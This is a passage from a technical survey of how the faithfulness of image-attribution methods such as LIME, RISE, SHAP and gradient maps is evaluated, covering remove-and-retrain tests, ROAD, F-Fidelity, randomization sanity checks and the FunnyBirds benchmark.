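K is the number of combinations, M is the number of methods, and rank_k runs from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. With three methods, one that came first in ten of 18 combinations and second in the other eight would have an MRR of (8 · 1) / (18 · 3), or about 0.15. Across all four collections, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41 (lower is better). The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is very small by comparison. The ImageNet result is also hard to reconcile with the other tables, because the gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet despite winning every listed comparison.

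Averaging makes it harder to choose settings that favour one method, but someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and adding or removing a competing method can change the ranks. Averaging also requires many more runs of the classifier. A more basic problem is that it treats every setting as equally informative. If random orders beat established methods on both sides of the ranking with a particular fill, it would make sense to leave that fill out, since it would mostly add noise. For the two-pixel model, averaging the ranks from the black and white tests would tie the two maps and hide the fact that each is correct for a different change to the image.

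## Retraining the classifier on masked images

Jain and colleagues retrained a network on images with parts blacked out to get better explanations. Several tests of faithfulness use similar retraining to make removal scores more trustworthy.

### ROAR

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains new networks for every attribution method it tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the procedure:

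1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels, such as 50 percent, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They used five shares and trained five networks for each, which makes 25 networks per method and dataset.

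A ResNet-50 classified 76.7 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. With a random 90 percent of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.5 percent. The argument for retraining is that most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from a lack of information.

The best-known result is that several popular methods did worse than a random order. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after retraining:

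| Order of removal | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge filter (ignores the network) | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals backwards. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are variants of SmoothGrad. The first averages the squared gradients, and the second takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME, RISE or occlusion.

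The shape of the removed area may explain part of these differences. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. With half of each picture removed, retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and 28 percent if they formed one rectangle. Neither kind of removal uses information about a network, so beating scattered random removal is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

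Blurring a map before ranking the pixels also improved its ROAR result in 76 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons. They point out that blurring can't add information about the network. But it can improve the ranking by averaging out noise, so the random rectangle is the stronger evidence. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on small images. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than the paper's own method until that method's maps were smoothed too.

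LIME and occlusion hide whole segments, so their maps would probably benefit from this bias toward connected areas. Shuffling the attributions among the same segments would be a fairer control.

### A different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. However, ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, and a network may not use all the information available to it.

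Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the difference retraining makes on generated data with 16 features, four of which contained the signal that determined the label. All 16 also contained the same random noise, at different strengths. They removed the 12 features without the signal first, which they considered the worst possible order. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed that the ranking was bad.

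However, the original model does use those 12 features. A least-squares fit gives them weights that cancel the noise shared by the other four, so removing the 12 leaves that noise uncancelled. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four features alone. Both results are correct, but only the one without retraining describes the original model.

Removal tests assume that a network's output on masked images is meaningful and reflects how that network treats ordinary images. ROAR makes the output meaningful by training a new network, so the output no longer reflects how the explained network treats ordinary images.

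### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also lets a network learn from the mask itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a task where the class is the side of the picture an object is on. Masking with a good map hides the object, but the retrained network can infer the class from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the good map poorly.

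They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the masked image,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is what the visible pixels add about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known. If the object is equally often on either side, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, because the mask fully determines the class and the visible pixels add nothing.

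To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy for one method's masks, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures. A second network could identify pixels filled with the mean colour almost perfectly, so the masks could be recovered from the masked images.

The leak may also explain why, in a later test on small images, adding noise to Grad-CAM maps improved their ROAR results even though it made the masks less connected. The outline of a Grad-CAM mask can reveal the class, and noise breaks up that outline. This result seems to conflict with the random rectangle's, but a random rectangle reveals nothing about the class.

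### ROAD

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to detect and leaves the network unchanged. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognize the exact averages.

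They ranked eight gradient-based methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the rankings from different tests agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least influential first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least influential first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most influential first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
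| With against without retraining, least influential first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new fill. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. The improved agreement is encouraging, but two tests can agree and both be wrong. The leak also can't fully explain the disagreement seen without retraining, since the original network couldn't have learned what the masks reveal. Missingness bias seems a more likely cause.

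ROAD keeps the network being explained and reduces unwanted changes to the image, but it makes it less certain that the hidden content is gone. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so the fill can restore much of what a scattered mask removes. With large segments, the fill instead becomes a smooth patch that may be easy to notice, and Rong and colleagues tested the fill's visibility only on randomly scattered pixels. ROAD also gives smoother maps better results. In Song and colleagues' comparisons, blurring improved the ROAD result 78 times out of 81.

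### F-Fidelity

Another way to prevent the leak is to train with masks that don't depend on any attribution map. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) continue training a copy of the classifier on images with up to 10 percent of the pixels hidden at random. They then use the same copy to test every attribution method.

The test hides a random half of a map's top-ranked pixels, but never more than 10 percent of the image. In an image of 1,000 pixels, it would hide 50 of the top 100, but only 100 of the top 500. The score is the average loss of accuracy over 50 repetitions per image, and it should be large. A second score is computed the same way from the lowest-ranked pixels, and it should be small.

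The extra training worked as intended on a ResNet for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Hiding 10 percent of the pixels lowered the original network's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 percent, but the retrained copy's accuracy fell only from 73.1 to 73.0 percent. On a vision transformer, however, the training lowered accuracy on complete images by about three points.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the test could detect bad maps. They made six versions of each map with increasing amounts of noise and compared the test's ranking with the expected one. In this table, 1 means the test put the versions in the right order when hiding top-ranked pixels, and −1 means it reversed them.

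| Maps | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random part hidden, no extra training | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In three of the four cases, hiding a random part of the top-ranked area was enough without any extra training. This resembles Wang and Wang's experiment with scattered pixels inside Grad-CAM's area, and it probably helps for the same reason, by making the masks of different maps more alike. The check also assumes that the original maps were faithful, because noise would not necessarily make an unfaithful map worse.

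F-Fidelity ranked Grad-CAM above the plain gradient on both Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Testing these two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. Zheng and colleagues did not test LIME, RISE or occlusion.

F-Fidelity makes the classifier's output meaningful for images with small random masks, while keeping the network close to the original. Because it draws many random masks, its results also depend less on a single removal order. But the masks often leave important content visible. If an object fills 40 percent of the picture, the test never hides more than a quarter of the object, and the scattered holes may leave every part recognizable.

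### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, match the training images to the test exactly. Their in-domain single deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide every image into a 4 by 4 grid of patches.
2. Continue training the classifier, with one random patch deleted from half of the images.
3. For each test image, delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
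4. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

The missing patch is chosen at random, so the mask reveals nothing about the class. The choice of fill also mattered much less than in ordinary removal tests. When Hesse and colleagues trained and tested with random noise or a blur instead of a constant colour, the rankings of the methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively.

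The extra training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 percent. It changed the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.049, compared with a difference of 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The retrained model is therefore similar to the original, but the change is still more than a third of the difference between those two architectures.

These are some of the scores on ResNet-50:

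| Method | With extra training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Gradient, ignoring signs | 0.127 | 0.183 |

RISE ranked seventh of the 19 methods tested on this network. Hesse and colleagues did not include LIME. They could not have tested occlusion fairly, because the 16 falls are themselves occlusion attributions, so occlusion with the same patches and fill would get a perfect score by definition. RISE averages over masks that hide about half of the picture, so it can differ from occlusion without being wrong. The images it masks are also still unlike those the network was trained on, which had at most one patch missing.

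BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small areas of the image, scored 0.797 with its own attributions, much higher than any method scored on the ResNet. A high score is expected when the evidence is nearly additive, because the effects of single deletions then describe almost everything the network does.

In this test, the network's output on masked images is meaningful and the mask adds no information about the class, but the network is again slightly different from the original. The tradeoff is that the test doesn't represent combinations of patches, a simplification that Hesse and colleagues accept.

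### Redundant evidence

EITHER shows why this omission matters. As with sensitivity-n when it hides one segment at a time, the correlation is undefined. In a real network, tiny differences would determine the order. The single deletion score therefore cannot credit Shapley values for identifying the two useful segments. ROAR can, if the images contain no other evidence, because accuracy falls once both segments are removed, which happens sooner with a map that ranks them first. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal for this reason.

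Retraining creates a further problem when the images contain redundant information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose segments 1 and 2 each identify which of two classes an image belongs to, segment 3 is irrelevant, and the classifier uses only segment 1. A faithful map assigns all the importance to segment 1. Removal without retraining confirms this at the first step, because accuracy falls when segment 1 is removed. But a network retrained without segment 1 learns to use segment 2 and loses no accuracy.

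A random order can then score better than the faithful map. The map gives segments 2 and 3 attributions of zero, so a program might always remove segment 3 second. In that case, the retrained network still has segment 2 and gets every image right. If two segments are removed at random instead, a third of the images lose both useful segments. The network has to guess on those images, so its accuracy drops to about 83 percent.

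Hooker and colleagues describe this failure for very simple models that ignore some features, and suggest recomputing the attributions after each round of retraining. They consider recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute. But a deep network can also learn to ignore a cue that duplicates another.

The lighter training in F-Fidelity and the single deletion score can have the same effect to a smaller degree, because it rewards the network for being able to use a second cue. With the most damaging patch deleted, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.9 to 54.0 percent after Hesse and colleagues' training. The network may have learned to ignore the blank patch, as intended, or to use evidence elsewhere in the image that it had not relied on before. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, and in the second case the test would understate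 how much the original network depended on the patch.

F-Fidelity has another problem with EITHER. If each segment covers a third of the image, the 10 percent limit prevents it from ever hiding a whole segment, so every map could score close to zero. ROAD avoids the problems caused by training because it queries the original classifier. It would detect the reliance on segment 1 alone, provided its fill removes the segment's content. For EITHER, it would show a fall only after both useful segments were removed.

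## Randomization checks and tests with a known answer

Removal tests change the image, while a randomization check changes the network by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. If the map for a photograph of a bird looks the same afterward, it can't have depended on anything the network learned.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two such checks. The first randomizes the network's weights. They randomized the layer closest to the output, computed a new saliency map, then randomized the next layer as well, and continued down to the layer closest to the image. On an Inception network this took 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

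The second check shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it matches the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. The network could only do this by memorizing the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same after training on random diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

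They compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions, computed once with the signs and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and compared the directions of the edges in the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, and the correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

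Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that failed the test with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Even a single layer of random filters responds differently at an edge than on a plain surface, so its gradients can trace the edges in a picture. Integrated Gradients also preserves the outline because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and that difference doesn't depend on the network. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that removing this multiplier reduced the SSIM between the original and randomized maps by almost half. The rank correlation was close to zero with or without it.

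### Do black-box methods pass by construction?

Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods. Black-box methods compute a map from the classifier's scores alone, so they can't fail the way Guided backpropagation does, by modifying the signals inside the network in a way that can hide the effect of the weights. Sakowicz argues that black-box methods must therefore pass the randomization checks, because if random weights or labels make the scores wrong, the map will be wrong too. This conclusion is too strong, because different scores can produce the same map.

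EITHER is a simple counterexample, since occlusion gives all three of its segments zero. If randomizing the weights produced a network that returned 0.001 for every image, occlusion would again give three zeros. Occlusion would therefore fail the check even though it uses only the network's outputs. Shapley values would pass, since they would change from 0.45, 0.45 and 0 to three zeros.

The image and the fill can also determine part of the map regardless of the classifier. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, filling a background segment with black leaves the picture unchanged. Occlusion and Shapley values then give that segment exactly zero for every network, so the maps for the trained and random networks are both blank outside the digit. LIME's default fill also leaves plain segments unchanged.

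This plays the same role in masking as the multiplier does in Integrated Gradients. LIME can preserve some of the image's structure in the same way, as we would expect from the link Garreau and Mardaoui found between LIME and Integrated Gradients.

A random network's output also depends on the picture. In a photograph of a dog in front of a plain wall, hiding the fur will usually change the output more than hiding the wall, whether or not the network has learned anything about dogs. The maps for the trained and random networks may then both highlight the dog, and both would be faithful.

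### When segment outlines look like agreement

Superpixels make the comparison harder because the segmentation doesn't depend on the classifier. If LIME explains a trained network and a random one using the same segments, both maps have the same boundaries, including the outline of the dog. A person may see the dog in both maps, and the shared boundaries can also inflate their SSIM.

For two patches A and B at the same position in the two maps, SSIM is

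[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Every pixel in a LIME segment has the same value, so a patch that lies inside a segment has no variance in either map. The second factor is then exactly 1, whatever the attributions are. Only the averages can lower the result, and they don't lower it much. For example, four large segments might have these (invented) attributions:

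| Segment | Trained network | Random network | SSIM inside the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.6, so the maps differ on which segments matter, but SSIM is 0.80 inside every segment. Patches that cross a segment boundary would lower the average SSIM, but there are few of them because the segments are so large.

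Real maps show similar problems. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, although its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found that guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern on one detector, Faster R-CNN, when the detector's weights were random. The pattern raised the SSIM with the original map even though it shifted across the image.

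Comparing the signed attributions segment by segment avoids this problem. It also helps to shuffle the trained network's attributions among the same segments and measure how similar the shuffled map is to the original. If the random network's map is no more similar to the original than the shuffled map is, the apparent agreement comes from the segment outlines.

### Runs on masking methods

Few researchers seem to have run these checks on masking methods, and the published examples here test methods related to RISE rather than LIME or KernelSHAP. Sakowicz cites *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), which adapts RISE to object detectors, as experimental confirmation of his argument.

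*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) tested S-RISE, a version of RISE for face recognition. A method could look convincing by always highlighting the centre of the face, so the researchers replaced the network's weights with ones trained for unrelated vision tasks. The maps became meaningless, though the researchers judged this by eye, and replacing all the weights at once makes the check easier to pass.

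*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports randomization results for a method that uses random masks to explain how far apart a network places two images. The test used 1,000 masks and compared a picture of a bee with one of a fly. Shuffling layers cumulatively, from either end of the network, gave maps whose rank correlations with the original were between −0.18 and 0.30. Shuffling single layers gave correlations of 0.11, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.92. The method uses only the network's outputs, so the 0.92 probably means that shuffling that layer hardly affected how the outputs varied from mask to mask. If so, an unchanged map would be correct.

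A low correlation is hard to interpret for LIME as well, because its maps often change with the random seed, as *SAM* (2020) also reports. Drawing new masks for the randomized network may change the map even if the attributions that the map estimates stay the same. Using the same segments and masks for the original and randomized networks removes this source of difference. Running LIME again on the original network with new masks would show how much of the change is sampling noise.

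### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

If randomizing a network changes which parts of the image its output depends on, a faithful map has to change too. A faithful method must therefore pass the check in such cases, but an unfaithful method can also pass, because a map can change for reasons unrelated to what the network uses. For example, a program could use the weights only to seed a random-number generator and draw its map from that. Every change to the weights would produce a completely new map, so the program would pass with an excellent score.

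Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for SSIM. Among maps with given patch averages and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, which random noise achieves. Ranking methods by how much their SSIM falls therefore favours noisy ones. This probably helps the plain gradient and would put LIME at a disadvantage, because LIME's maps are flat within each segment. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, mentions a later version of the randomization check that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. The averaging makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the preference for noise.

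Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only a little when layers are randomized from the top down. The lower layers stay intact until the end. If their output doesn't depend on a patch of lake or grass, randomizing the layers above can't make the network's output depend on it, so a faithful map should still give the patch zero. Shapley values do this because of the dummy axiom. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around each layer, and the logits of a ResNet-34 were still clearly correlated with the originals after a layer was randomized.

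This may help explain why the randomization checks and removal tests give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did badly on weight randomization, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, which filled regions from a blurred copy of the image. Neither result settles whether its maps are faithful, because a method that always favors object edges could do well in a removal test if the network happens to rely on those areas.

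Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps are weak evidence about the method. They argue that photographs with a single centred object can have the same problem. In causal terms, the task affects both what the network learns and which images the method explains, so a test on one kind of task cannot isolate the effect of the network.

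### Images with several objects

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not be expected to favor. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. For the same picture, the first network's map should highlight the shape, and the second network's map should highlight the digit.

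In another task, they put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. Five classes, including espresso, determined the label, and the other five, including baboon, were irrelevant. After training, a ResNet-18 got about 77 percent of new pairs right. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and Guided backpropagation each highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network.

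Guided backpropagation therefore passed a check it had failed on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the checks may be too weak to distinguish methods. Their evidence is mostly visual and covers only two gradient methods, but it shows that a failure on one task doesn't rule out a method in general.

The known answer in these tasks is not certain. The label of a pair depends only on the espresso, but the network could use the baboon to identify which photograph to ignore. Hiding the baboon might then change the output, in which case a faithful map would give the baboon some attribution.

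Mosaics apply the same idea to an existing classifier. The tester arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the map for each class highlights the right photograph. The grid may be out-of-distribution, since the classifier was trained on single photographs. Each segment should stay within one photograph, because a segment that crosses a border mixes evidence for two classes.

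The result of such a test also depends on whether the score is a probability or a logit. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat each give their class a logit of 4, and these are the only classes, the probability of "dog" is 0.5. Hiding either animal reduces its logit to zero, so the probability of "dog" falls to 0.02 when the dog is hidden and rises to 0.98 when the cat is hidden. Occlusion therefore gives the dog 0.48 and the cat −0.48. Both values are correct for the probability, but a test that ignores sign and expects all of the attribution to fall on the dog would count half of it as wrong. If the score were the logit for "dog", the cat would get zero.

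### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided fills in the test itself by drawing the images with 3D software. Each of their 50 invented bird species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene again without it. They also removed up to five random parts from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images, so that incomplete birds in the test would resemble the training data. They counted an incomplete bird as every species it could still belong to.

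They compared each map with the effects of removing parts of the image, using 500 test images. For most of the tests, they turned the map into a list of important parts, with a threshold chosen to balance leaving out important parts against including superfluous ones. These are the main results for the masking methods, with Integrated Gradients (IG) for comparison. Higher is better throughout.

| Network and method | Sufficient parts found | Prediction kept with only the listed parts | Prediction changed without them | Irrelevant parts left out | Rank correlation with removal effects |
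|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LIME | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | – |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, IG | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| VGG16, LIME | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | – |
| VGG16, RISE | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| VGG16, IG | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, LIME | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | – |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
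| Vision transformer, IG | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

(The paper rescales the correlations so that 0.5 means no correlation. The last column reverses this.)

LIME was about as good as Integrated Gradients at finding the parts that mattered, and better than RISE in nearly every comparison. Its lead over Integrated Gradients on the transformer is less certain, because when Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer a second time, the share of predictions kept with Integrated Gradients changed by 0.11, about as much as LIME's lead.

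The published overall scores give a very different impression, with LIME at about 0.3 and RISE between 0.62 and 0.78. But Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's map as only marking pixels important or unimportant, with no degrees of importance to compare, so they gave it zero on two of the three qualities they averaged. They conclude that LIME cannot communicate meaningful importance scores, but LIME's coefficients are such scores, and the test did not use them.

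RISE's results are harder to interpret. Its correlation was 0.58 on the transformer, the highest of all 24 combinations of network and method, but only 0.12 on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods have trouble with small parts. RISE's offset may also contribute. RISE gives positive scores even to pixels that the network ignores, and the test adds up the scores of all the pixels in a part, so a large wing can get a higher total than an eye just because it is larger. This can produce a good correlation if the network relies more on large parts, and a poor one if it relies more on small parts.

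The offset could also affect another test, which selects two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should give that species' pair more attribution than the other map does. If one species has a higher average score over all the masks, RISE's raw map for it will tend to be higher everywhere. That map will then give more attribution to both pairs, so only one of the two comparisons will be correct, for a score of 0.5. RISE scored 0.61 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.98 for Integrated Gradients. Repeating the test with Banzhaf values, which have no offset, would show whether the offset is the reason for RISE's lower score.

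The test removes parts cleanly, but LIME and RISE still cover segments with their usual fills when they make their maps. The networks were trained on birds with missing parts, not on birds behind grey or black patches, so a poor score can come from the fill as well as the scoring rule.

### Is the planted cause the one the network uses?

The designer of an artificial data set knows what determines the label, but the network may rely on something else that predicts it equally well. For example, a bird species might be identifiable from its beak and wings alone, and also from its tail and feet alone. If the network uses only the beak and wings, a map that highlights the tail and feet is wrong. The map would still get full marks for finding sufficient parts in FunnyBirds, because any set of parts that identifies the species counts as correct.

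The other FunnyBirds tests can catch this error because they run the network, whose prediction would probably change if only the tail and feet were visible. Training on incomplete birds also reduces the problem, since the network has to learn to use whichever parts remain. Hesse and colleagues also found that removing a background object lowered the correct class's logit by less than 5 percent in at least 99 percent of cases for the three networks in the table.

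However, running the network doesn't give a single correct attribution for each part. The rank correlation compares the map with the effect of removing one part at a time, so it has the same difficulty with redundant evidence as occlusion. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually.

It is easier to verify that a network uses a planted trigger. In the test by Sun and colleagues, the trigger almost always produced the chosen label, which is strong evidence that the network used it. Yet LIME and KernelSHAP often missed at least part of it. But a trigger that overrides everything else is an unusually simple cause. A method that finds it may still fail on an ordinary photograph, where the prediction can depend on many weaker cues and on how they combine.

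## Comparing methods and optimizing for the faithfulness score

Papers that propose a new masking method usually compare it with LIME, RISE or SHAP as complete packages. These packages differ in their scoring rules, segments and number of masks, and in whether they score segments or single pixels. If RISE does better than LIME in such a comparison, its scoring rule may not be the reason.

### Testing each part separately

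Pihlgren and Främling therefore combined the parts in more than 300 ways. They explained the predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for the first picture in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which took close to a billion runs of the networks. They scored the maps by SRG, replacing pixels with the picture's mean colour in ten steps. The table gives the average SRG in percent. In the fixed order, the masks that hide or show almost everything come first.

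| Masks | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400, random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 400, fixed order | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, fixed order | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the four rules nearly tie. This is mostly expected because the version of LIME tested is an unweighted linear fit, which ranks segments in the same order as RISE and prediction difference given enough random masks. SHAP weights the masks differently and can produce other rankings, but it scored less than two points lower. SRG ignores the sizes of the attributions and is therefore unaffected by RISE's offset, so the tie does not show that the rules are equally informative.

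With only 50 random masks, LIME and SHAP do much worse than RISE. They fit a linear model, which for a grid of 49 segments has 50 unknowns (49 coefficients and an intercept) to determine from 50 scores. The model can match every score exactly, including irregularities specific to those masks, and even small irregularities can cause large errors in the coefficients. RISE only takes averages, which are noisy but don't have this problem. The usual LIME program adds a ridge penalty, which would probably reduce these errors, but Pihlgren and Främling left it out.

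Random masks also did better than the fixed order for SHAP, even though the fixed order imitates SHAP's default. SRG may favour random masks because most of its ten steps, like random masks, leave substantial parts of the picture hidden and substantial parts visible. The fixed order instead starts with nearly complete and nearly empty pictures.

A second comparison averages over all the ways of choosing masks, and shows the effect of the segments and of scoring pixels individually:

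| Segments and scores | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, per segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

For every rule, SLIC beats the grid and pixel scores beat segment scores. With segment scores, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst rules in the same row differ by about one point. With pixel scores, SLIC adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, which is about as large as the effect of the rule. The number of masks matters more than the segmentation method or the rule, since going from 50 random masks to thousands adds almost ten points for RISE.

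RISE leads in every row of this table, but only because the averages include the runs with 50 random masks. Without those runs, LIME would average 17.9, SHAP 17.7 and RISE 17.5.

Some of the advantage of pixel scores may also come from how the test works. When all pixels in a segment have the same score and a removal step ends partway through the segment, the choice of which pixels to hide is arbitrary. Pixel scores break these ties, and with them the test hides the middle of a segment before its edges.

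A comparison of complete methods can therefore favor either one, depending on the number of masks. With 50 random masks, RISE scores more than twice as high as LIME, but with 400 it scores slightly lower. Based on their results, Pihlgren and Främling question studies that compare the original programs without correcting for such settings. A fairer comparison would give every rule the same segments, fill and masks, and change one of these at a time.

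The study tested three networks from 2012 to 2015, and newer networks can respond quite differently to masking. It used a single metric, and filled hidden areas with a flat colour both when making the maps and when testing them. SLIC's advantage might be larger or smaller with inpainting, or on a vision transformer that deletes tokens.

### Testing the metrics as well

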